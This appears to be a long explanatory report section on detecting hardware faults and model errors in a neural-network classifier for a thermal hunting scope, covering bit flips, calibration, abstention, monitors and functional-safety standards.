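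Chen and colleagues tested Ranger on 32-bit and 16-bit numbers and expected it to work on 8-bit numbers too, because a bit flip would still have to cause a large change to do harm. However, *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) found that in 91 percent of activation layers in the 8-bit networks tested, Ranger's limits were the lowest and highest values the format can hold, so even a large change in those layers would stay within the limits.

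Shorter numbers also make a random flip more harmful relative to the range, because more of their bits are high ones. *Statistical Modeling of Soft Error Influence on Neural Networks* (2022) derives the typical (root-mean-square) change for activations between −$b$ and $b$:

$$\sigma_8 \approx \frac{b}{\sqrt{6}} \qquad\qquad \sigma_{16} \approx \frac{b}{\sqrt{12}}$$

If $b$ is 3.0, an 8-bit activation typically changes by 1.2 and a 16-bit one by 0.87. Both changes are far smaller than the 10¹⁹ in the floating-point example.

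A range check could still be useful in the accumulators, where a flipped high bit makes the 32-bit total far too large. The chip would have to check the total before clipping it to 8 bits, because clipping brings an oversized total back into the valid range.

Software can also detect a corrupted weight by comparing it with its neighbours. *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals* describes a network trained so that the weights in each row approximately follow a combination of smooth curves. If one weight deviates strongly from this pattern, the software estimates the correct value from the others. At the median of six tests, this roughly doubled the time the network could run without a memory reload before its average error rose by 5 percent. Ordinary error-correcting code multiplied that time by 1.62. These networks predicted quantities instead of assigning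 labels, so the gain for a classifier is unknown.

Checksums are a more direct solution for 8-bit networks. In *Vectorized in-Place CRC*, Perlo, Ruospo and Sanchez (2026) embed them in the stored weights without using extra memory.

### Faults that leave no visible trace

In *DOC*, Turco, Bellarmino and colleagues (2025) at Politecnico di Torino combined a check of values that takes little computation with stored test pictures. They tested this on ResNet-20, a small classifier with 32-bit floating-point weights, using the ten-class picture set CIFAR-10. They injected 4,160 permanent faults, each changing one bit in a weight.

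In the first phase, the device adds up the activations after each layer. If the sum is more than six standard deviations above the average for fault-free pictures, the device stops and reports an error. This check caught 98.5 percent of the wrong labels that the faults caused. In the remaining cases, about 1.4 percent, the sums looked normal after every layer.

The second phase checks the margin between the two highest class scores, because faults that left no visible trace changed the label only when this margin was narrow. If the margin is below a set threshold, the device classifies test pictures whose correct answers it has stored. A wrong answer to any of them reveals a fault.

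| Test pictures | Wrong labels caught | Dangerous faults found | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.53% | 17% | Very little |
| 1 | 99.11% | 51% | 6% |
| 5 | 99.62% | 87% | 28% |
| 21 | 99.67% | 92.5% | 116% |

The first two columns of results differ so much because a few flips of the highest exponent bit cause most of the wrong labels. Each such flip can ruin almost every picture. The paper describes the faults without a visible trace as 1.4 percent of critical faults, but they actually account for 1.4 percent of wrong labels. Counted individually, 83 percent of the dangerous faults escaped the first phase. In a hunting scope, such a fault might affect only a few views, but one of them could show a person in brush.

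The extra computation in the last column follows from the paper's finding that about 5.5 percent of ordinary pictures trigger the tests. With 21 test pictures, the tests add more computation than processing every picture twice would. But unlike a second run on the same picture, a test picture with a known answer can reveal a corrupted weight.

The example scope could run one test picture per second. At 30 images per second, this would add about 3 percent to the computation, and all 21 pictures would take 21 seconds. Test pictures don't depend on the number format, so they should also work with 8-bit weights, though the Torino team was still developing a version for such networks. They would rarely catch a flipped activation, because the error disappears with the next image.

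A follow-up paper, *Evaluating tensor-related metrics for early fault detection in CNNs* (Turco, Ruospo and colleagues, 2026), compared several ways to summarise a layer's output. The best detected between 88.63 and 97.13 percent of critical faults and caused about 0.3 percent of all runs to be repeated unnecessarily. In the scope, that would be one unnecessary repeat roughly every 11 seconds, which the hunter wouldn't notice.

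### A second network that reads the class scores

The class scores can suggest an error even when every activation is within its limits. *ESupNNet* (Cano-Páez, Entrena and Lindoso, 2026) describes a classifier that labelled a handwritten 5 as a 7 after a bit flip. For a real 7, this classifier usually gives "6" its lowest score, but after the flip "6" had one of the highest scores.

ESupNNet is a small second network that learns to recognise such mismatches and requires no changes to the main network. It takes the main network's class scores as input and predicts whether a fault has caused a wrong label. To train it, the researchers flipped bits in the main network's weights and biases and collected the resulting scores, along with scores from fault-free runs.

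Across five classifiers, ESupNNet detected 91 to 95 percent of the wrong labels caused by a single flip. It increased the number of weights and biases by about 1 percent or less. But it raised false alarms on 2.6 to 12 percent of correctly labelled images. At 30 images per second, that would mean about one to four false alarms every second, far too many to show the hunter. The scope could use the alarms only to trigger another check, such as comparing the weights with their checksum.

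The false-alarm rate was lower for networks with 1,000 classes than for those with ten, perhaps because more scores form a more distinctive pattern. The example scope has only three classes. Its faulty scores in the earlier example were 1.2 for "person", 2.0 for "game animal" and 0.6 for "other", which a real deer could easily produce. A supervising network for the scope would probably have to read the main network's internal activations as well as its scores. Cano-Páez and colleagues suggest this extension but did not test it.

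A second, smaller network can also classify the picture itself, as a check on the main one. *A New Online Fault Detection Mechanism for Neural Network Applications* (De Paola, Esposito and colleagues, 2025) compares the two networks' labels over a series of pictures. If they agree less often than usual, the main network probably has a fault. This method detected between 78.60 and 97.79 percent of faults. It suits persistent faults, because a single disagreement may only mean that the smaller network is wrong.

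### A reliable check for a "Stop" sign, and for a person

A simple rule can also check the label. *Hybrid Convolutional Neural Networks with Reliability Guarantee* (Doran and Veljanovska, 2024) proposes a traffic sign classifier whose "Stop" label is accepted only if a separate check confirms that the sign is an octagon. Less critical labels, such as a parking ban, need no confirmation.

The check uses edges found by the network's first layer. Software measures the distance from the centre of the shape to its edge all the way round, which gives a curve with eight peaks for an octagon. It converts the curve into a short string of letters and compares this with the string for a stop sign. The device does the check's calculations redundantly, for instance by doing each multiplication twice and repeating it if the results differ. The rest of the network runs without this redundancy, which avoids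 most of the extra work of duplicating everything.

Unlike the other checks in this section, the octagon rule also catches some model errors. If the network labels a round sign "Stop", the check rejects the label even when the hardware is working correctly. But it can't recover a stop sign that the network has missed.

The design is still a proof of concept. Doran and Veljanovska report no detection rate. Their unoptimised program took 649 seconds to run the first layer with redundant multiplications, while standard software ran the same layer in 0.05 seconds. They expect dedicated hardware to be much faster.

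In the example scope, the same rule would be dangerous if a designer replaced "Stop" with "person". The scope would block the trigger only after the check had confirmed a person, so a failed check would leave the trigger free. A safe design has to reverse the rule. The scope could require confirmation of "game animal" before it frees the trigger, or use a separate person check that can block the trigger but never free it.

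Such a check for people might look for a warm, human-sized object with a head above wider shoulders. The scope could estimate the object's size from its distance and the number of pixels it covers. Recognising a person is much harder than recognising an octagon, because a person's visible outline changes when they crouch, carry a pack or stand behind branches. Deer are warm too, so warmth alone doesn't distinguish them from people.

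A distant person also takes up very few pixels. If each pixel covers 10 centimetres at 300 metres, a standing person is about 17 pixels tall and 5 wide. Doran and Veljanovska considered a picture of 227 by 227 pixels barely large enough to find the edge of a stop sign.

A strict rule for recognising people would miss many of them, while a loose one, such as "any warm object between half a metre and two metres tall", would include most deer. A check that doesn't depend on the picture may be more practical. Hunters in a group could carry small radio transmitters, and the scope could block the trigger whenever it received a signal from the direction of aim. This would protect the group but not a hiker without a transmitter.

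### Silent repair or an alarm

Doran and Veljanovska point out that range clipping masks failures instead of detecting them. It keeps the device running without delay, which is useful in a car that can't stop mid-bend. But a corrupted weight stays in memory, and nobody learns that the device needs attention. In the example at the start of this section, the display showed "game animal" with 73 percent after clipping, so a hunter would have had no reason to doubt it.

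After an alarm, the device can reload its weights, and the hunter knows not to trust the label. But some alarms are false. In Ranger's test, one new picture in 10,000 exceeded the limits even though the hardware was working correctly. At that rate, a scope that processes 30 images per second would raise a false alarm about every five and a half minutes, and many hunters would soon ignore the warning.

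The scope can avoid most of these warnings by running some checks before it alerts the hunter. It first reruns the classifier on the same image. If the new activations are within their limits, the cause was probably a soft error that has already cleared. Otherwise, it reloads the weights and runs the classifier again. If the activations are still too large, it classifies a stored test picture. If the answer is wrong, the fault is probably permanent. A correct answer suggests that the original image is unfamiliar, and the classifier should abstain.

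Doran and Veljanovska's program also contains a counter that could determine when to warn the user of a failure. Each error adds a fixed amount to the counter, and each correct operation subtracts one until the counter reaches zero. A single error therefore produces no message, but several in quick succession push the counter over its limit, and the program reports a failure.

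## How does a classifier err on sound hardware, and how are those errors caught?

A classifier can err on sound hardware because the image contains too little information or differs from the training images. Error-correcting memory and checksums don't help in either case, since the hardware is handling every number as designed. The device has to find other signs that an answer is doubtful.

### Few pixels and little contrast

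Each time the distance doubles, a target covers a quarter as many pixels. The standing person in the earlier example was about 17 by 5 pixels at 300 metres and would be about 8 by 2 or 3 at 600 metres. At that distance, a crouching person and a roe deer facing the camera may both be blobs about five pixels tall. *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026) gives 9 by 9 pixels as the usual upper limit for a "small" infrared target.

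Coarser cameras have this problem at much shorter range. In images from the roadside camera in *Image Processing Algorithms Analysis for Roadside Wild Animal Detection*, a moose at 150 metres is about three pixels long and a smaller deer is one or two pixels wide. The researchers needed an expert to confirm which training images contained animals. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) reports that performance drops sharply once a drone's image is smaller than the spacing of the finest grid on which the detector evaluates the image.

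Foliage breaks up a person's outline, and someone who sits or crouches no longer shows the outline of a head above wider shoulders. *Multispectral State-Space Feature Fusion* (2025) lists partly hidden people among its detector's typical misses, and warm objects that resemble people among its false alarms.

Warm weather reduces contrast in thermal images. According to *The Paired Thermal Channel Is Two Orthogonal Axes* (2026), conventional systems convert the temperatures a thermal camera measures into an 8-bit greyscale image and discard the originals. On a winter night, the scene might span 25.5°C, so each of the 255 steps between shades represents 0.1°C, and a jacket 10°C warmer than the ground differs from it by 100 shades. On a summer afternoon with sunlit rock in view, the scene might span 51°C, so each step represents 0.2°C, and a jacket 1°C warmer than the ground differs from it by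 five shades.

*Real-time Deer Detection and Warning in Connected Vehicles* (Puppala, Sarasua and colleagues, 2025) reports that a thermal deer detector for cars kept an accuracy of 88 to 92 percent in difficult conditions where ordinary cameras stayed below 60 percent. The detector's main limitation was range, because its camera had a resolution of only 256 by 192 pixels.

A detector's confidence can change with the background even when the person stays the same. Zhang and Su (2026) showed this in *Correctness Metric Matters* by swapping the backgrounds around people in infrared drone images. They note that pavement and parked vehicles hold heat in patches that look much like a pedestrian at low resolution.

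### What the training pictures leave out

According to Hindustan Times, a home security camera in Florida recorded a woman sweeping her porch in brown sportswear and alerted her that a brown bear was moving in her yard. Her brown clothes are the most likely cause, though the article describes no test of that. When another customer wore a clown mask in front of the same brand of camera, the alert correctly described a person. It is hard to predict from the outside which unusual sights a network will handle well.

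These cameras work in colour and produce whole descriptions, so the example scope wouldn't necessarily make the same mistake, but it would make a similar one, because clothing also changes how a person looks in infrared. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a pedestrian detector that is trained in summer and then used on people in winter clothes. The orange of a hunting vest wouldn't help a thermal classifier, because a thermal camera doesn't register colour.

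Animals can be missing from training too. If none of the labels fits, the network can't give a correct answer. The scope's label "other" helps only if its training pictures included something similar. Adding more labels can also cause new errors. In *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026), a British wildlife classifier labelled 7.6 percent of the roe deer pictures (407) as fallow deer, although the test set contained no fallow deer. An older model with fewer British species made that mistake six times. This confusion is mostly harmless for a hunter, but each added animal label is another that the classifier could wrongly give to a person.

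*Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026) warns that wildlife models tend to learn the cameras as much as the animals, so their accuracy routinely drops at a new site. A new infrared sensor, or an old one that has drifted, can have the same effect. As a thermal sensor warms up, its elements respond less evenly, and the image may develop stripes or spots that the training pictures lacked. People can also deceive a classifier on purpose, although Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues judged that attacks meant to hide objects are difficult to carry out in the real world (*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*).

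### How accuracy drops in new places

Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, tested small detectors for drones that search for missing people. On thermal images, the standard detector YOLO11n found 54.5 percent of the people and raised about one false alarm in every seven images. As far as the researchers could tell from the file names, none of the test images came from recordings used in training.

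Testing a detector on recordings that weren't used in training can give a much lower score. Venkat and Anjali's own smaller detector found 32.7 percent of people when the training and test images came from the same recordings, and 12.3 percent when they didn't. Frames taken seconds apart are nearly identical, so in the first case the network had trained on images very similar to many of the test images. The size of the gap is uncertain because Venkat and Anjali had chosen some settings using images from the test recordings. They also found that 66 of the 103 test pictures in one version of a well-known set of mountain-search photographs were exact copies of training pictures.

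Published accuracy figures can overstate how well a classifier will perform in the field. *YOLOatr* (2025) reports up to 99.6 percent accuracy for vehicles in military-style thermal images, at distances up to 5 kilometres. Vehicles are larger and often hotter than people, and the paper treats test images less closely related to the training set as a harder problem. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) describes a classifier for African wildlife that scored 99.1 percent on held-out images from its own collection and identified 90.1 percent of species correctly in other collections. The two scores measure slightly different things, but the second is much closer to what a buyer would experience.

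Results were worst for people who kept still. Venkat and Anjali flew a colour camera over a person in earth-toned clothes, and that person was among the detector's 16 most promising spots between 0 and 7.5 percent of the time. They also describe a real search in which another team ran a detector on 18,759 video frames. That detector had found 84 percent of people in a standard test, but in the search it produced no useful lead, missed members of the search party, and labelled bushes, rocks and branches as people.

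### Why a score of 90 percent isn't a 90 percent chance of being right

A class's softmax percentage need not match how often the network is right. In the first worked example, "person" got 69 percent. Doubling every class score raises that to 88 percent, which makes the network look far more confident. But the classes stay in the same order, so the network is right exactly as often as before.

Training encourages this inflation. It rewards a high share for the correct label, so even after the network labels nearly all its training pictures correctly, it can improve its result by making all the scores larger. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) credits Guo and colleagues with establishing that modern, accurate networks are systematically overconfident.

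A classifier is calibrated if its scores match its success rate. Of the pictures it labels with a score of 80 percent, about 80 percent should be labeled correctly. To check this, engineers sort test pictures into groups by score and compare each group's average score with its share of correct labels. The average gap, weighted by group size, is the expected calibration error. For example, a scope might label 600 pictures with an average score of 95 percent and get 90 percent right, then label another 400 with an average score of 70 percent and get 60 percent right. Its expected calibration error is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07.

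The usual repair is temperature scaling, which has nothing to do with heat. As *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) explains, engineers divide all class scores by one number $T$ before softmax, and choose $T$ on pictures that they kept out of training:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

With $T = 2$, the 69 percent for "person" becomes 53 percent. The label stays the same, because dividing all scores by the same number never changes which is highest.

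Temperature scaling works only for pictures like those used to choose $T$. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested it on satellite images with simulated clouds. For one model under moderate cloud, the calibration error was 0.400 before scaling and 0.403 after. Fog or summer heat could have a similar effect on a scope that its maker calibrated on clear, cold nights.

*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that older networks became even more overconfident on unfamiliar pictures, while recent ones were often underconfident on familiar pictures and stayed better calibrated on unfamiliar ones. A scope maker would have to measure whether its own network is overconfident or underconfident.

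Underconfidence can be dangerous too. Zhang and Su studied a training method meant to improve calibration, which counts a detection as correct only if its box overlaps the true box by at least half. For a distant person 4 pixels wide and 12 tall, a box shifted two pixels sideways and one pixel vertically overlaps the true box by only 30 percent. The method so treated many detections that were on a person as errors and lowered their scores. In the images with the least contrast, the calibration error rose from 0.069 to 0.076. When Zhang and Su measured correctness by the distance between the boxes instead, calibration improved. In Version B of the example scope, a distant person whose score was too low could fall below the threshold, and the scope would not block the trigger.

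### Refusing to answer

Abstention means that the classifier gives no label when its answer is too doubtful. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) defines the two quantities that engineers trade against each other. Coverage is the share of pictures that get a label, and selective risk is the average cost of the errors among those pictures. If every error costs the same, they are:

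$$\text{coverage}=\frac{\text{pictures labelled}}{\text{all pictures}} \qquad \text{selective risk}=\frac{\text{wrong labels}}{\text{pictures labelled}}$$

Suppose the maker of the example scope tests it on 1,000 pictures, 100 of which show people. Without a threshold, the scope gets 100 pictures wrong, including ten in which it labels a person as game. The last two columns show how many of the 100 people Version B would leave the trigger free for, depending on how it handles a blank display.

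| Threshold | Labelled | Wrong | Coverage | Selective risk | Trigger free on a person, blank frees it | Trigger free on a person, blank blocks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100 | 100% | 10.0% | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 950 | 72 | 95% | 7.6% | 15 | 8 |
| 70% | 850 | 37 | 85% | 4.4% | 25 | 6 |
| 90% | 600 | 12 | 60% | 2.0% | 45 | 4 |

A higher threshold lowers both coverage and selective risk. At 90 percent, the scope labels only 600 pictures but is wrong on 2 percent of them instead of 10 percent. However, this threshold makes Version B, as defined at the start, much more dangerous. The scope no longer blocks the trigger for many people whom it recognised correctly but with less than 90 percent confidence, so the number of unprotected people rises from 10 to 45.

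If a blank display blocks the trigger, the number falls from 10 to 4. This is a smaller improvement than the fivefold drop in selective risk suggests, because some of the dangerous errors in this example have very high scores. At a threshold of 90 percent, the scope would also block the trigger for 359 pictures with no person in them.

Abstention works only if wrong answers tend to have lower scores than right ones. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) found that this ordering got worse as test images became less like the training images, so classifiers kept answering when they were wrong. Temperature scaling improved calibration in these tests but did not improve the selection of images to refuse. It lowers the scores of right and wrong answers together, so once a designer adjusts the threshold to match, the classifier refuses nearly the same images.

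### Recognising an unfamiliar picture

An out-of-distribution detector checks for images unlike those in training, whatever label the network gives them. A common method compares an image's activations with those from training images. Suppose that in the two-neuron example, training pictures of people give activations close to 2.0 and 1.0, and pictures of deer give activations close to 0.5 and 2.5. A tractor with a warm engine, which the training set lacked, gives 5.0 and 5.5. The last layer computes scores of 9.3 for "person" and 8.0 for "game animal", so the display shows "person" with 79 percent.

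Both activations are below the limit of 6.0 from the previous section, so range supervision does not flag them. But the pair lies 5.4 units from the typical person and equally far from the typical deer. If nearly all training pictures lie within 1.5 units of the typical example of their class, the device can classify the tractor as unfamiliar and leave it unlabeled.

The example also shows why a high score is weak evidence that an input resembles the training data. Large activations produce large differences between class scores, which softmax turns into high confidence. *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* (Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr, 2026) describes the general problem that a network fits its function to the training examples but still outputs an answer in regions where it had none.

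Ferreira and colleagues argue that engineers should judge monitors by how many wrong predictions they catch, because some unfamiliar images are harmless and some familiar ones are dangerous. A deer in the first snow of the year may look unlike the training pictures and still get the right label. A person behind the kind of brush that appears in hundreds of training pictures may be labeled a deer. An out-of-distribution detector would reject the first picture and accept the second.

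*Know When to Abstain* (2025) points out that many abstention methods nevertheless use the same measurements as out-of-distribution detectors. The two differ mainly in what engineers test them for.

### Other networks as a second opinion

An ensemble is several networks trained separately for the same task. If they disagree about a picture, at least one is wrong, and the device can abstain. Ensembles also improved the order in which the selective classifiers above refused pictures, but temperature scaling did not.

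Comparing the labels of several networks can fail to catch an error when all of them get the same picture wrong. *Fail-Controlled Classifiers* (Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "double fault" for the share of such pictures. If two networks each err on 100 of 1,000 pictures and their errors are independent, they should both be wrong on about ten. But networks trained on the same pictures lack the same examples. If neither has seen a person crouching in a thick jacket, both may label that person a deer, and their agreement then makes the wrong label look more reliable.

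A safety wrapper is separate software that either passes on a classifier's label or rejects it. SPROUT, which Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues (2026), in *Design, framework and benchmark of safety monitors for black-box classifiers*, developed at the University of Florence, needs no access to the inside of the classifier. For images, it combines five signs of doubt:

- how far the highest softmax share is below 100 percent
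- how evenly the shares are spread over the classes
- whether one particular second network agrees with the label
- how strongly a group of five other networks agrees
- how well a network trained to compress and rebuild familiar pictures can rebuild this one

A small decision program turns these five numbers into a yes or no. The Florence team trained it on the results from three sets of pictures and tested it on a fourth, then rotated the sets. For one classifier, SPROUT reduced the share of wrong labels that reached the user from 16.7 to 3.3 percent on photographs of food. It caught almost all errors on the ten-class CIFAR-10 set but only a few on flowers and facial expressions. None of the sets contained thermal images, so its value in a scope is unknown.

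SPROUT also made image classification about five times slower, so a scope that could classify at most 30 images per second would drop to about six. Agreement with the five other networks, one of the slowest signs to compute, accounted for nearly half of the decision program's reliance on the five signs. The two signs based on softmax accounted for about a third and take almost no time to compute. A faster wrapper could use only those two, though it would probably miss more errors.

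A second network can also recover people whom the first one nearly missed. Venkat and Anjali had a small detector pick the 16 most promising spots in each search photograph and a second network, running on the ground, score them again. The second network could not recover anyone outside those spots, but the share of people found still rose from 44.9 to 53.7 percent. False alarms fell on average, though the change varied so much between places that it may have been due to chance.

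### A second kind of sensor

Two sensors are most useful together when different things cause them to err. A sunlit boulder may look like a warm body in a thermal image, but a colour image shows a boulder. The thermal camera still works in the dark, when the colour camera is of little use. Zhang and colleagues also recommend combining sensors as one defence against deliberate deception, since a disguise then has to work on all of them.

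Version B should block the trigger when either camera reports a person. If it blocks only when both do, it protects fewer people than it would with one camera. Suppose the thermal camera misses 10 percent of people and the colour camera misses 40 percent. If their errors are independent, both would miss 4 percent. But if 5 percent of people stand behind brush too dense for either camera, at least 5 percent will go undetected, however well the cameras detect everyone else.

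### Why ten frames aren't ten witnesses

A scope that processes 30 images per second can wait a third of a second and compare ten labels before it trusts one. If the network is wrong on 10 percent of frames and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is

$$0.1^{10} = 10^{-10}$$

or one in ten billion. Even under a majority vote, at least six of the ten would have to be wrong, which would happen about once in 6,800 cases.

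But a person hidden by a branch in the first frame is still hidden a third of a second later. Suppose that 8 of every 100 people are hidden so badly that the network gets every frame wrong, and that it gets about 2 percent of frames wrong for the other 92. The average error is still about 10 percent per frame, but the chance that all ten frames are wrong is now about 8 percent, or 800 million times the figure for independent frames. Using ten frames instead of one therefore reduces the error only from 10 to 8 percent.

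Assuming that errors are independent can also make a system look worse than it is. Stadelmann and colleagues calculate that a classifier with a 5 percent error rate, applied to 30 pictures of one object, has a 78.5 percent chance of making at least one error. If its errors cluster on a few difficult objects, fewer objects are affected, but each of those gets many wrong labels.

In tests, comparing successive frames has helped more against false alarms than against missed people. When Venkat and Anjali gave one of their detectors a short memory over several thermal frames, false alarms fell from 0.20 to 0.11 per frame, but they found no clear gain in the number of people detected. Comparing frames can filter out noise that appears in only one of them, but it helps less when a person blends into a warm hillside in all of them. Frames from before and after the hunter takes a few steps would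 be more informative than ten in a row from the same spot, because a branch that hid someone may no longer be in the way.

The scope can also require more evidence to free the trigger than to block it. It could free the trigger only after the network labels ten frames in a row "game animal", so that a single "person" label among them blocks the shot. This protects people whom the network recognises only occasionally. But if the network mistakes a deer for a person in 1 percent of frames, and these errors are independent, the rule also blocks the shot at about 10 percent of deer.

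### Which of these checks also notice a hardware fault?

A score threshold catches a hardware error only if the error lowers the top score below the threshold. In the earlier example, the wrong label "game animal" scored 59 percent after the flip, above a threshold of 50. The supervising network by Cano-Páez and colleagues, which uses the whole pattern of class scores, caught most such errors, but it was trained on examples of hardware faults, unlike an ordinary abstention rule.

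Checks on a classifier's activations can detect both flipped bits and unfamiliar images, because either may produce unusual values. The monitor that Geissler and colleagues built in 2023 checks for memory faults and for noisy or blurred images, though it would probably catch fewer memory faults in a scope whose classifier uses 8-bit numbers.

A flipped weight in one network does not affect a second network with its own weights, so De Paola and colleagues could detect most faults by comparing the two networks' labels. SPROUT relies heavily on the same kind of comparison and should therefore detect many hardware errors, but its benchmark included no bit flips. In most designs, both networks also run on the same chip, so a low battery could disturb them together. A second sensor with its own processor and power supply avoids this shared failure.

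Comparing frames removes errors that affect only one image, but is much less effective against a corrupted weight. The "ghost" objects that Qutub and colleagues traced to stuck weight bits appeared in most of 15 consecutive frames, so a vote over those frames would have confirmed them.

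## How can the chance of a dangerous error be bounded before use?

A scope maker can bound the chance of a dangerous error by testing the classifier on enough pictures and injecting enough faults, but the bound holds only for conditions like those in the tests. A risk budget combines the rate of hardware faults per hour of use with the rate of model errors per person viewed. Under the assumptions below, the example scope would miss a person through a model error thousands of times as often as it would suffer a dangerous bit flip.

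### From a hazard to a requirement

Hazard analysis works from a possible harm back to its causes. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes the usual steps. Engineers list what could hurt someone, judge how likely and severe each case is, choose a safeguard and turn it into a requirement they can test.

The main hazard with the example scope is that it fails to recognise a person and the hunter shoots them. This could happen because the training pictures included too few people crouching in thick jackets, a flipped bit changed one of the network's weights, or the screen froze while showing "game animal". More training pictures could help with the first cause but not the other two.

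IEC 61508, the general safety standard for electronics, ranks a design that avoids the hazard as the best safeguard, followed by a protective device and then information for the user. Version B's interlock is a protective device. Version A only informs the hunter, which is the lowest-ranked safeguard.

*Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, by Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues at the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, describes a camera system that stops a robot arm when a person comes near. The researchers' top requirement was that a forceful collision should be improbable. From this they derived the requirement that the network have a "sufficiently low" rate of missed people, and they took the number from an existing machinery standard. They consider it impossible to fix a network's performance requirements at the outset, so they revise them after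 each round of tests.

Safety engineers also separate random hardware failures from systematic ones. A neutron strike is random, so engineers can estimate how often it happens but can't predict which scope it will hit. A systematic failure recurs whenever the same conditions occur, and only a change to the design, the manufacturing or the way people use the device removes it. Model errors are systematic. The term for their cause in car safety standards is "functional insufficiency", meaning the system works as built but not well enough to be safe.

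### Which standards apply to a learned classifier?

| Document | Edition in force | Malfunctions | Poor performance on sound hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | 2010 | Yes | Not for AI |
| ISO 26262 (cars) | 2018 | Yes | No |
| ISO 21448 (cars) | 2022 | No | Yes |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (AI in cars) | 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 (AI in any industry) | 2024 | Guidance only | Guidance only |
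| MIL-STD-882E (US military) | 2012, changed 2023 | As hazards in general | As hazards in general |

IEC 61508 is the natural starting point for the scope's interlock, because it covers products that have no safety standard of their own. But the established standards don't cover AI, and some forbid it, according to the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), a reprint of ISO/IEC TR 5469.

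TR 5469 sorts AI components into three classes. Existing standards are enough for Class I. Class II needs extra methods, which engineers can identify. For Class III, nobody knows a sufficient set of methods. The ordinary code that does a network's multiplications can be Class I, but the trained network is more likely to be Class II or III. TR 5469 also grades how a device uses AI. Version B would get the highest level, A1, because the network's output automatically determines whether the trigger moves.

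A new edition of IEC 61508 will adopt these classes. IEC closed voting on its hardware part on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027, according to its *Standards Development*. The draft scope in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* covers Class II software only in combination with ISO/IEC TS 22440. The hardware can receive a safety integrity level, the standard's grade of reliability, whatever the class of the software. A maker could therefore get a hunting scope's chip certified and still have no accepted way to certify the network.

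The unfinished TS 22440 will contain requirements for AI inside safety functions, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*. ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence* lists the part with worked examples as a project whose comment period ended in April 2026.

Standards for cars are further along. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a failing chip, and ISO 21448 covers systems that perform too poorly even though nothing is broken. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), also known as ISO/PAS 8800, extends both to AI. It requires each project to make its own argument, backed by evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptably low. It sets no detailed requirements for how the AI must perform, because the uses of AI vary too much and the technology changes too fast. The safety case for traffic cameras by Geissler and colleagues was an early example of such an argument,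 though it covered only soft errors.

The equivalent for US military equipment is MIL-STD-882E, whose current text is the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023). AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* explains that the analysis must include hazards from AI. The standard sorts software into five categories by how much control it has. Software in the lowest category has no effect on safety, and AEDC (2026), a US Air Force test organisation, requires only a written statement for it.

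*Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) describes the military standard, MIL-STD-882E, as offering a general method but few specific measures, and proposes borrowing some from the car standard, ISO 26262. NDIA, a US defence industry association, reports that a review had found 62 gaps in MIL-STD-882E by 2024 and could lead to a new edition.

### Why classical methods fit a network badly

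Classical safety engineering starts with a written specification, and engineers trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it. A neural network has training pictures instead of a specification, and they never cover every case. Engineers also can't fix one error in isolation, because adding pictures of crouching people to the training set, for example, may change how the network labels other pictures.

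Safety standards assume that the same input always gives the same output. A trained network with fixed weights normally meets this assumption, as TR 5469 notes. Two engineering students at Chalmers University, Ericsson Klein and Alverstedt Karlsson (2026), instead describe networks as probabilistic in *Functional safety approval of an AI-based person-detecting safety product*, and see this as the main mismatch with the standards. A more serious difficulty is that a camera almost never delivers the same image twice, and nobody can write down the right answer for all possible images. The students' own system, which recognises people at a gate, reached 97 percent accuracy at best, with a small group of people in one unchanging place.

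Training also lowers the average error, but a network can have a low average error and still do badly on rare pictures. The National Academies give the example of a classifier that used snow in the background to tell bears from dogs. A test would expose this only if it included dogs in snow or bears without it.

The report recommends dividing the intended use into scenarios and setting an accuracy target for each. A separate team should specify and collect the test data. One scenario for the example scope could be a person crouching in brush at 200 metres on a warm evening.

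Some assumptions cannot be tested until a product is in use. For example, engineers can test a detector of unfamiliar images only on unfamiliar things they have thought of. The National Academies conclude that current machine-learning components fall short of safety-critical standards and need a redesign.

Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) argue in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* that a driverless freight train could already be certified at speeds up to 120 km/h, even if it detects obstacles only with cameras. Conventional software would control everything else. The train would have three detection modules with two channels each, and any disagreement would put it into a safe state. They calculate fewer than one hazard per 10 million hours.

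The two positions differ mostly over how much a good architecture can compensate for a weak network. Peleska and colleagues' figure holds only if the channels err independently. They don't if something hides an obstacle from every camera, as dense brush did in the earlier two-camera example.

### How many people must the scope recognise without a miss?

Let $p$ be the chance that the scope misses a person. The chance that it recognises $n$ people in a row is $(1-p)^n$. To get an upper bound with 95 percent confidence, engineers look for the miss rate at which a clean test would be only 5 percent likely:

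$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 in the rule of three comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. To show with 95 percent confidence that the miss rate is below 0.1 percent, the maker needs to test the scope on 2,995 people without a miss. A scope that misses one person in 1,000 would still pass such a test about one time in 20.

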